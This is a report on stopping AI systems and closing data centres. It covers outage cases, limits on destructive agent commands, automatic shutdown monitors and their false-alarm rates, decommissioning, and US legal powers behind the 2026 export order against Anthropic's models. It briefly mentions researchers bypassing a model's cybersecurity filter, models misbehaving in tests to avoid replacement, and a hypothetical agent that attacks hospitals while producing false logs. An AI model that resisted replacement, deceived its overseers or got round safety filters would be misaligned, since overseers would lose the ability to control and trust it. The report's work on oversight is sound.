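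The largest outage of this kind involved no AI agent. On October 4, 2021, during routine maintenance at Facebook, now Meta, a command meant to measure spare capacity cut every connection between the company's data centres. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Engineers had also programmed the company's DNS servers, which supply the internet addresses of its sites, to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one location fails, but this time every location lost contact, so all the servers withdrew and Facebook's sites became unreachable.

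Engineers couldn't repair the network remotely because their tools relied on it. They had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted nearly six hours, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026).

### Limiting what one command can do

These cases suggest several checks that a company can use to stop a bad command before it takes effect. Suppose a data-centre operator uses an AI agent to find idle servers, and the agent mistakes a busy hall for an unused one. It then sends a command to turn off all the hall's machines and erase their disks.

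The command fails if the agent has permission only to read usage figures. Railway already offered keys limited to a single project, and using one would have restricted the PocketOS agent to that project. But people often choose broad permissions to save time later, so an operator shouldn't leave the choice to whoever sets up the agent.

If the agent does need permission to turn machines off, the next check is approval by two people. By default, Kiro requests authorisation from the developer using it, who may just want the job finished. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, which brings in a colleague with less at stake. The colleague can still approve a command without reading it properly, especially if the agent sends dozens a day.

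The operator can then separate turning off the hall, which is disruptive but reversible, from erasing the disks, which may be permanent. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, including deletions of backups, so that a customer can undo them. Abdelwahab's rule is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". If the operator in the example follows this rule, the hall may shut down, but the data will still be there when somebody notices.

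Even if both reviewers made a mistake, the operator's software could limit the damage by refusing any command that affects more than, say, 5 percent of the machines at once, and by trying each change on a few servers first. Facebook's audit tool was supposed to catch dangerous commands, but when it failed, nothing else stopped this one from reaching the entire network. Johnny Young, a cybersecurity specialist, told Communications of the ACM it was alarming that the tool could be a single point of failure. Enforcing a second limit in a separate program would give some protection against a bug in the first.

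The last protection is practising restarts. Facebook had long run "storm" drills in which staff took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never simulated losing the entire network, but the drills had taught them to bring services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. After the Dutch outage, one of Google's storage teams planned monthly emergency drills with data-centre staff.

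Destructive commands should require approval and a delay, but emergency stops should not, whether a shift engineer or a heat sensor triggers them.

### Automatic stops as a safety measure

So far, automation has mostly caused the problems, but AI companies also want software that stops dangerous agents faster than people can. Perez found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 AI incidents he analysed. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, people mostly lacked the technical capacity, not the legal authority. Two language models classified the incidents, so the figures are rough. They support building more ways to stop agents, but they don't establish that software should decide when to use them.

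OpenAI intends to let software decide in some cases. On September 2, 2026, it told Democratic Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The company wants its responses to become stronger as a problem gets worse, ending in "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", as quoted by Axios. For now, a person makes the decision under the company's 30-minute rule.

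Speed is the main argument for removing the human responder from the decision. In 30 minutes an agent can copy files, create new accounts or send thousands of requests, and at night the responder may take several minutes to reach a computer. An automatic stop also avoids the problem of the Somerville escalator, where riders did not press the stop button. But a mistaken stop would take effect just as quickly.

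A company can delegate shutdown authority to software much as it does to a shift engineer. Someone senior approves in writing what the software may stop and on what evidence, and a named person is responsible for those settings. The software alerts staff as soon as it acts. It should not be able to erase weights or logs, which investigators will need, and a person should decide when the system restarts. The agents it monitors must not be able to change its settings.

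Outsiders have little evidence for judging how well OpenAI's plan would work. The company did not give Casar and Matsui the logs from the Hugging Face incident, a refusal that Casar called deeply concerning. Without the logs, Congress can't check how OpenAI's newer monitoring would have handled the incident or how many harmless jobs the same settings would have interrupted.

### How many stops would be mistaken?

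Even a very accurate monitor will stop mostly harmless sessions if dangerous ones are rare enough. Suppose an AI company runs 10 million agent sessions a year and 10 of them are dangerous. Its monitor stops 9 of those 10 and 1 in every 100,000 of the rest. That comes to about 100 harmless sessions, so about 100 of the year's roughly 109 stops are mistakes.

The company then adds a second check, perhaps a human reviewer, which confirms 90 percent of true alarms but only 10 percent of false ones. That leaves about 8 of the 9 true alarms and 10 of the 100 false ones. All these figures are invented.

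| | Monitor alone | Monitor and second check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions stopped | 9 | About 8 |
| Dangerous sessions missed | 1 | About 2 |
| Harmless sessions stopped | About 100 | About 10 |
| Share of stops that are mistaken | 92% | 55% |

The second check prevents 90 mistaken stops but also, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so it lets 100 harmless sessions continue for every dangerous one. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a stop causes.

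If a mistaken stop costs one user $50 of lost work, the second check saves $5,000 for each dangerous session it misses. An agent that breaks into a hospital could easily do more than $5,000 of damage. The company should therefore stop the session immediately and review the alarm afterwards, when it can correct a mistaken stop at little cost.

If each alarm shut down an entire data centre at a cost of $5 million, the same review would save $500 million for each dangerous session it missed. Few sessions are likely to do that much harm, so here the review should come before the shutdown. It would reduce the company's mistaken shutdowns from about two a week to 10 a year, which is still far too many for most operators. A facility shutdown therefore needs stronger evidence than one alarm and one review, such as several alarms from unconnected sources or proof that narrower stops had failed.

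The arithmetic also depends on a low rate of false alarms and a second check that can catch the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 session in 1,000, reviewers would face about 27 false alarms a day and might stop reading them carefully. A reviewer who sees only the evidence that misled the monitor may make the same mistake.

The harm from a wide shutdown is easy to underestimate, as one false alarm showed. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account in an automated action that affected many customers, according to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026). Railway regained access to the account about 20 minutes after its first alert, but the outage lasted about eight hours because disks, computers and network links all had to recover separately. Even machines that Railway ran outside Google became unreachable, because they relied on routing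 information stored on Google Cloud. Google had given no public explanation for the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it, and one Railway customer had already made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

Software can sensibly stop a whole hall for overheating, because thermometers measure the danger directly and waiting can destroy the equipment. A monitor that judges an agent's behaviour has much weaker evidence, so it should start by stopping only the session. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for example, already sells a switch that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's whole account. A person should normally have to approve a facility shutdown based on suspicious behaviour. A company worried about delay could adapt OpenAI's 30-minute rule, so that once the evidence has met the higher standard, the shutdown goes ahead unless someone on duty rejects it in time.

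## What must happen before a data centre is closed for good?

Decommissioning is the slowest of the four kinds of stop. The company must move its customers out before turning off the machines, and far more people can object to the closure than to a shift engineer shutting down a hall.

### Why companies close data centres

A data centre's chips lose their value sooner than its buildings. VietTimes' *Vòng đời thực tế của một trung tâm dữ liệu kéo dài* puts the economic life of a data centre at 10 to 15 years, although in theory it could run for 20 to 30. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. An old chip may still work, but a newer one does more with the same electricity, which matters where power is expensive or the site can't get more.

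A company can often replace the chips and keep the building, unless its lease runs out. *euNetworks to Shut Down Amsterdam Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that the fibre company euNetworks is leaving its Amsterdam data centre because its lease is ending. A company can also close data centres because demand has moved elsewhere. ServiceNow, which sells business software, says in *Accelerating Cloud Evolution with Hyperscalers* that it will retire some of its own data centres by the end of 2028 as it shifts towards the large cloud providers.

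Sometimes a data-centre operator removes a tenant but keeps the building. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its Malaysian unit Speedmatrix on the Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed companies. The next day, the data-centre operator DayOne began telling its lenders that it was ending Speedmatrix's contracts for 18 megawatts of capacity. Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says the relationship will end within 90 days.

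Debt may soon close more data centres than age does. CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, owed $47.5 billion at the end of September 2026, with almost $11 billion of it due in 2027, according to Globes' *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*. Its operating profit for the quarter was $207 million, while its net interest bill was $846 million. The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* reported that in late November the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 70 percent chance of default within five years. The company had met all its lenders' financial tests up to the end of September, and its management expects to cover the coming year's obligations.

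CoreWeave is one of the young AI cloud companies known as neoclouds. The research firm Gartner expects more than 80 percent of them to "cease independent operations", according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. Elon Musk has warned that over 200 AI infrastructure companies could face severe difficulties, though Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall as Elon Musk warns 200 AI infrastructure companies could* notes that his company SpaceX competes with them. Both forecasts are about companies, not data centre closures. If a stronger company buys a neocloud, the machines will probably stay on.

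### The steps of a planned closure

*The Data Center Exit Playbook* (Rothenberger, 2026) says a company should leave a data centre in several phases and end with validated evidence. Companies divide the work differently, but a typical order is as follows.

| Step | Who usually signs | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Business case and approval | Senior management or the board | Lenders, joint-venture partners, years left on a lease |
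| Inventory and map of dependencies | The head of infrastructure and the owner of each service | Machines that nobody can account for |
| Notice to customers | The commercial and legal heads | Notice periods, guarantees of capacity |
| Migration | The owner of each service, after testing it elsewhere | No space or power at the new site, failed tests |
| Trial switch-off | The manager who approves changes to live systems | A user nobody knew about |
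| Final power-down | The facility manager | A service still running |
| Erasure of data | Whoever checks the result, after the legal department agrees | A lawsuit, an investigation, record-keeping rules |
| Resale or disposal | Finance and export-compliance staff | Lenders' claims on the hardware, export licences, waste rules |

The business case compares the cost of staying with the cost of leaving, including rent on an empty building and payments to customers. After approval, staff list every machine and find out what depends on it. They also have to check outside the building, because machines elsewhere may rely on those inside, as Railway's did on Google Cloud.

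Customers get anything from a couple of weeks to several years to leave. euNetworks' customers had about a year from the first public reports. Equinix, a large colocation company, announced on July 30, 2026, that it would end one of its services in Osaka on December 31, giving customers five months. At the short end, CUDO Compute's *Planned maintenance* (2025) gave notice that a cloud location in Lagos would accept no new rentals from December 3 and that anything customers still had there after December 16 would be destroyed.

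These customers often have customers of their own. Equinix is also closing its MU1 data centre in Munich, where the hosting firm INGATE keeps equipment. INGATE has told its clients that it has already secured space elsewhere in the area (*Equinix MU1 Is Closing*, 2026). A tenant that finds no space can delay all the customers who depend on it.

Migration takes longest when there is a lot of data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could copy in under three minutes. The same link would need 46 days to copy 50 petabytes of customers' files and training data. Companies therefore sometimes turn off the machines and move them instead. When ITLDC, another hosting firm, had to leave a building due for renovation, it planned to move its virtual servers and colocated equipment first and its dedicated servers afterwards.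 It expected most services to be down for no more than three to five hours (*US3.MIA Datacenter Migration*, 2025).

Before the final power-down, engineers run a *scream test*, in which they disconnect a machine that appears to be unused, leave it intact, and wait for someone to complain. A weekend test could miss a program that runs only once a month, such as payroll. If nobody complains, staff stop the remaining software, then the storage and network equipment. They turn off the cooling last because the hardware is still hot.

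### Rules for customers who have to leave

The contract normally sets how much warning a customer gets of a closure. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, adds some protection for cloud customers who move to another provider. A customer need give no more than two months' notice to start the switch. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The provider must take care to keep the service running in the meantime. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

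These rules help a customer who wants to leave, but they don't set a minimum notice period for a provider that wants to close. They cover cloud services, so a colocation tenant, who owns the computers and rents only space and power, would have to rely on its lease or service contract.

Banks get more protection under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to have tested exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. Their contracts must include a transition period in which the provider keeps providing the service, and a way to recover data if the provider becomes insolvent or stops trading. In November 2025, EU regulators placed 19 technology providers under direct oversight, including Equinix and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

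The UK regime for critical third parties covers only providers that the Treasury designates. A designated provider must have arrangements for ending a service in an orderly way and returning customers' assets. Neither DORA nor the UK regime would protect a hospital that uses the same data centre.

### Erasing the data

Many companies erase data according to SP 800-88, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. Its announcement, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), explains that the new edition concentrates on running an erasure programme and leaves most of the technical detail to outside standards, such as IEEE 2883. Private companies do not have to follow the guidance unless a contract or regulator requires them to.

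The July 2025 draft of the new edition, by Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, distinguishes three methods:

- *Clear* removes data from the parts of a drive that a user can reach, which defeats simple recovery tools.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory, and the drive may still be usable.
- *Destroy* also makes recovery infeasible, and nobody can store data on the drive again.

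Staff can purge an encrypted drive by *cryptographic erase*, which means deleting the key and leaving the scrambled data behind. This is fast enough for a building full of drives, but it fails if someone kept a copy of the key. The draft advises against relying on it where keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is confident about where the copies are and how it manages them. The drives need power for this, so staff erase them before the electricity goes off or reconnect them later.

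Chandramouli and Hibbard also separate *verification*, which checks that the erasure technique finished correctly, from *validation*, which checks whether it protected the data. A machine that erases magnetic disks may run perfectly on a solid-state drive but leave the data readable, because solid-state drives don't store data magnetically. The certificate for each drive records its serial number, the method and tool, and the name and signature of the person who checked it. An organisation may decide not to complete certificates for large numbers of drives whose data has very low confidentiality, but a company that had kept model weights on the drives would have little excuse for skipping them.

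Someone must first confirm that the company is allowed to erase its data. The draft strongly advises system owners to ask the officials responsible for records and privacy. In the United States, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and deliberately destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers were suing it over copyright. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended that September. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would add further preservation duties.

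A duty to preserve evidence doesn't have to keep a whole site open, because the company can copy the evidence or store the drives. After an AI incident, though, investigators may want to know exactly how the machines were connected, so lawyers may reasonably ask for a delay before anyone dismantles them.

### Hardware, staff and the site

A lender with a claim on the chips can block their sale until it is repaid. Export controls apply to used chips as well as new ones. Sending the most powerful AI chips to China requires a licence, and a seller who knows that an American buyer plans to smuggle them abroad can also be liable. Speedmatrix's listing complicates even a move to another landlord, because suppliers need a licence to provide Speedmatrix with a wide range of American technology.

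An operator's environmental duties can continue after a data centre closes. NTT finished decommissioning one of its four data centres in Hemel Hempstead, near London, in November 2024 and removed four diesel generators. BeBeez's *NTT decommissions data center outside London* (2026) reports that the company applied to take the site off its environmental permit only in April 2026. In England, an operator surrendering such a permit must satisfy the regulator that it has dealt with any pollution risk. Separate rules cover the disposal of batteries, fuel tanks and refrigerants.

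Layoff rules can delay a closure, but many data centres have too few employees for the rules to apply. American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice before closing a site if 50 or more people there will lose their jobs. In the UK, an employer planning 20 or more redundancies at one site within 90 days must consult staff for at least 30 days before the first dismissal.

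### When the operator is insolvent

Insolvency can take the decision away from the company's managers. In the United States, a company that reorganises under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code usually keeps its management. The managers can run the data centre from day to day, so the machines tend to stay on, but unusual steps such as selling it need the court's approval. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee takes over and needs the court's permission to keep the business operating at all, so the machines tend to be switched off.

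Filing for bankruptcy stops creditors from seizing the chips unless the court allows it. A utility can't cut off the company just because it went bankrupt or left an old bill unpaid. But in a Chapter 11 case, the utility may end the supply after 30 days if it hasn't received adequate assurance of future payment. Regulators can still enforce safety rules against a bankrupt operator, and in *Midlantic* (1986) the Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in breach of state rules that protect the public from identified hazards.

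In the UK, an administrator takes control of an insolvent company and acts for its creditors. When the IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked data-centre customers for almost £1 million to keep the machines running, with smaller customers asked for £4,000 and the largest for £40,000. They warned that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks. Another company bought the data-centre business soon afterwards. The customers owned their data, but they couldn't get it back without electricity and staff at the data centre. A bank with a DORA-compliant contract would have the same problem if it had no copy of its data elsewhere.

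Customers who own their computers can also be left with nowhere to run them. The data-centre operator Core Scientific filed for bankruptcy in 2022 and ended its contract with NFN8, a cryptocurrency miner, the following year. According to ServerNews' *«Прогоревший» криптомайнер*, NFN8 had thousands of working machines that it couldn't immediately install elsewhere. NFN8 later filed for bankruptcy too, after a fire at another site.

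CoreWeave's loans show how much influence lenders could have at an AI data centre. The company borrows through separate entities and pledges the chips as collateral (The Business Times, *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta*). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, read seven of the loan agreements and found that the cash from each deal goes first to repaying that deal's loan. If CoreWeave defaulted, lenders could claim the chips but would probably want to keep them running where they are, because chips in a warehouse earn nothing.

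The same finance discourages operators from shutting a facility as a precaution. Cape Fear Advisors found in a second analysis that the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing. An operator that halted a cluster because of a suspicious model could lose the income that repays the loan. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that one recent CoreWeave loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three. If those customers don't renew, CoreWeave will need new ones for the loan's last two years, whether or not the chips are still competitive.

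### What happens to the models

The model weights in a closing data centre are usually copies, so staff can erase them with everything else once they have checked that another copy works. Retiring the model itself is a separate decision for the developer.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, some users' attachment to them, and the possibility that the models' own welfare matters. It was also concerned about safety, because some of its models had misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced. Anthropic did not promise to keep every old model running. OpenAI and Google publish schedules of when customers will lose access to retired models, but these schedules include no comparable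 promise about weights.

Storing weights is cheap, and investigators may need them after an incident. OpenAI locked away the weights of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack and did not announce that it had deleted them. But someone could steal or restart any stored copy. If a model is too dangerous to use, its developer has to weigh that risk against the value of the evidence.

Anthropic's promise would also be hard to enforce if the company failed. The Bankruptcy Code has no special rule for model weights, so a trustee would treat them as an asset to sell for the creditors' benefit. A developer could reduce this uncertainty by arranging in advance for another institution to hold its retired models' weights, with limits on who may run them.

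### What an emergency shutdown skips

An emergency shutdown skips the business case, the notice, the migration and the trial switch-off. There may also be no time to map dependencies, in which case the operator learns which services relied on the machines only when those services stop working. Layoff notices and permit surrenders aren't normally needed, because the company still intends to restart.

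Customers have little recourse. Mondaq points out that Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June cut off British users without warning. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and exclude liability for the customer's losses. A large customer might negotiate better terms, but most need a fallback. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione, head of the security firm Keeper Security, advises companies to list the models they use and the business processes that depend on them. Operators make the same inventory before a planned closure, and customers have to make it before an emergency.

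Some customers want the power to stop a supplier's AI as well as protection against losing it. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that companies are asking for contract clauses that let them stop the AI, because they can't unplug a system that runs on somebody else's computers. Few seem ready to use such a clause, since 79 percent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, ITPro reports.

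The duty to preserve evidence still applies in an emergency. Cutting the power erases any evidence in the machines' working memory. If it is safe to wait, responders can first cut the network links, then copy the memory before turning anything off.

A shutdown may also last so long that it becomes a closure. The company must then complete the closure steps it skipped, while its customers' data is still on machines that nobody may turn on. An order that stops the AI processors but allows the storage to run under supervision would let customers retrieve their files while the model stays off.

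## Which existing US powers could force a shutdown?

Congress has never passed a law that authorizes officials to halt an AI system, so officials who want to halt one must use a law written for another purpose. The Commerce Department used export controls this way against Anthropic on June 12, 2026, and two of the company's models were offline in under five hours. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

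### Thursday's phone call and Friday's letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but has filters that pass risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the filters and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

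At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. Eastern the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat it didn't describe. Both models were still online when the deadline passed.

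A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

Accounts from inside Anthropic and the White House differ on how much warning the company had. A source at the company told Herrera and Nolan that it received an ultimatum, with no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a threat. White House officials told Politico that they had first asked Anthropic to remove the models itself, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took about 75 minutes to come to the phone, according to Digital Today's summary of the Politico report. IAPP reports that officials also told Politico that export controls were "a last resort".

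Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic could supply either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, known as a *deemed export*. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

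Nobody switched off a data centre. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The letter didn't prohibit Anthropic from serving Fable to Americans, so if AI companies find a way to check their users' nationality, the same letter will cut off only foreigners. Export controls are therefore a poor tool against a model that is dangerous whoever uses it.

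### The reason for the order

Reports differ on how fully Lutnick's letter explained the restrictions. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Business Standard, the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter probably named a risk without giving evidence for it, since Anthropic also complained that it contained no specific details.

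The bypass may not have been the only reason for the export limits. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

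Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had done little more than ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

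### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by June 16 the talks were at an impasse. The letter had explained how to apply for a licence but evidently left the restart conditions unclear, because on June 18 two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the requirement and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

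Lutnick began restoring access on June 26, when he allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available again to users worldwide on July 1.

By then Anthropic's new filter was blocking Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The order concerned one bypass, but it also gave officials a say in Anthropic's future products. According to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for later models.

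### Was using a model an export?

Commerce didn't publish the June 12 letter, and Perez treats its legal basis as unstated. But Bloomberg published a copy on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cites. The first, the regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

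These private notices are known as "is informed" letters. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Anthropic letter covered all foreigners, though the regulation behind it concerns a short list of countries.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three things the government might control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it.

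Export law applies most naturally to Anthropic's model weights, but these never leave the company's servers when a customer asks a question, so controlling them would affect only its foreign employees.

A model's answer might count as technology if it contained the information needed to build a cyberweapon, for example, but Lutnick's letter named the models, not any kind of answer.

The remaining option is to restrict remote access, but Commerce's own past advice suggests it lacks that power. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it told companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under export controls. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce doesn't have this power yet. The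 bill is fairly weak evidence, since legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt, but the past advice is stronger evidence.

The government's best reply is that access to a model may be almost equivalent to a transfer if a foreign laboratory can use that access to copy the model's abilities. In this process, called *distillation*, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

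Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework plausible but doubted that it could support a blanket ban on access. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never rule on whether access is an export.

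### The GPT-5.6 delay

Meanwhile, OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month. On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request. The general release followed in July.

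No order compelled OpenAI to delay the public roll-out of GPT‑5.6, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company described its position as voluntary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still objected, writing that he favoured extensive testing but adding, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*).

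Two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic, a competitor, to withdraw its best models, and OpenAI must have known that refusing could have serious consequences. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". The GPT-5.6 case shows that officials can delay a release without citing any statute if the company wants to stay on good terms with them. It is weaker evidence of what they can do about a system that is already running, because OpenAI had nothing to switch off.

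### Four statutes and an executive order

The Brown University paper provides a harder case, in which a hypothetical AI agent breaks into hospitals and utilities from a colocation data centre. If the American firm running the agent trusted the false logs and refused to shut it down, could a federal official order the data-centre operator to turn off the machines?

Export controls would do little to force a shutdown. The Commerce Department could restrict foreigners' access to the agent, but running a program in Virginia for an American company doesn't require an export licence. The other candidates are powers over communications, foreign property, industrial production and federal computer systems. Laws on the electricity grid are a separate subject.

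#### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the law people usually mean when they claim that the president can switch off the internet. It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency or a "state of public peril". The president can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Data centres send almost everything through cables, so the stricter condition applies. An AI attack by a foreign government might meet it, but an American company's malfunctioning software almost certainly wouldn't.

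It is also unclear whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication. The Act's definition includes equipment and services "incidental to" sending signals by wire, and a government lawyer could argue that this covers servers that answer requests over the internet. A more natural reading covers only the cables and network equipment. Under that reading, an order would cut the agent off from the network but leave the computers running, which might be enough. Franklin Roosevelt used the radio power in the Second World War, and Congress added the wire power in 1942. No president has used either power to close a data centre.

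#### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

IEEPA, passed in 1977, is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then block or prohibit the use of, or transactions in, property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

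Those words could cover a data centre that has a foreign owner or houses a foreign customer's computers. Courts have read "interest" broadly. But the threat in the Brown scenario comes from an American firm in the United States, so the president would have to find a foreign element, such as evidence that another country's intelligence service was steering the agent.

The Act's Berman Amendment also bars the president from regulating the import or export of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on it to block the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that an AI model's output may be protected too, and concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order than export controls.

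The closest use so far of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to a shutdown order was against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on the act to ban Kaspersky from supplying software in the United States. The ban ended the supply of a foreign product but did not require any data centre to close.

#### The Defense Production Act

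The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders ahead of other customers' and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. Congress has since defined national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which would cover hospitals and utilities under attack.

The Defense Production Act could arguably be used to order a shutdown. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, the government can issue a directive requiring a company to stop making something or prohibiting the use of selected facilities. Read literally, this could include turning off a hall of servers. But the regulations are meant for reserving scarce goods when ordinary priority orders can't secure enough of them, and a dangerous AI agent isn't a shortage. A lawyer could reply that the directive allocates the computers to a safer use,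 though a judge might well regard that as a pretext.

The government has used its allocation power under the Defense Production Act to stop some activities. In April 2020, it restricted exports of masks and gloves to keep them for American hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. With AI, it has mostly tried to use the Act to obtain information or services from companies. The Biden administration cited the Act when it required developers to report on their most powerful models, and in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so an official would have to check that they were still in force.

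#### CISA's emergency directives

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the only body in this section that has ordered running computer systems to be shut off. In December 2020, after Russian hackers tampered with SolarWinds Orion, a network-management product, CISA told federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately.

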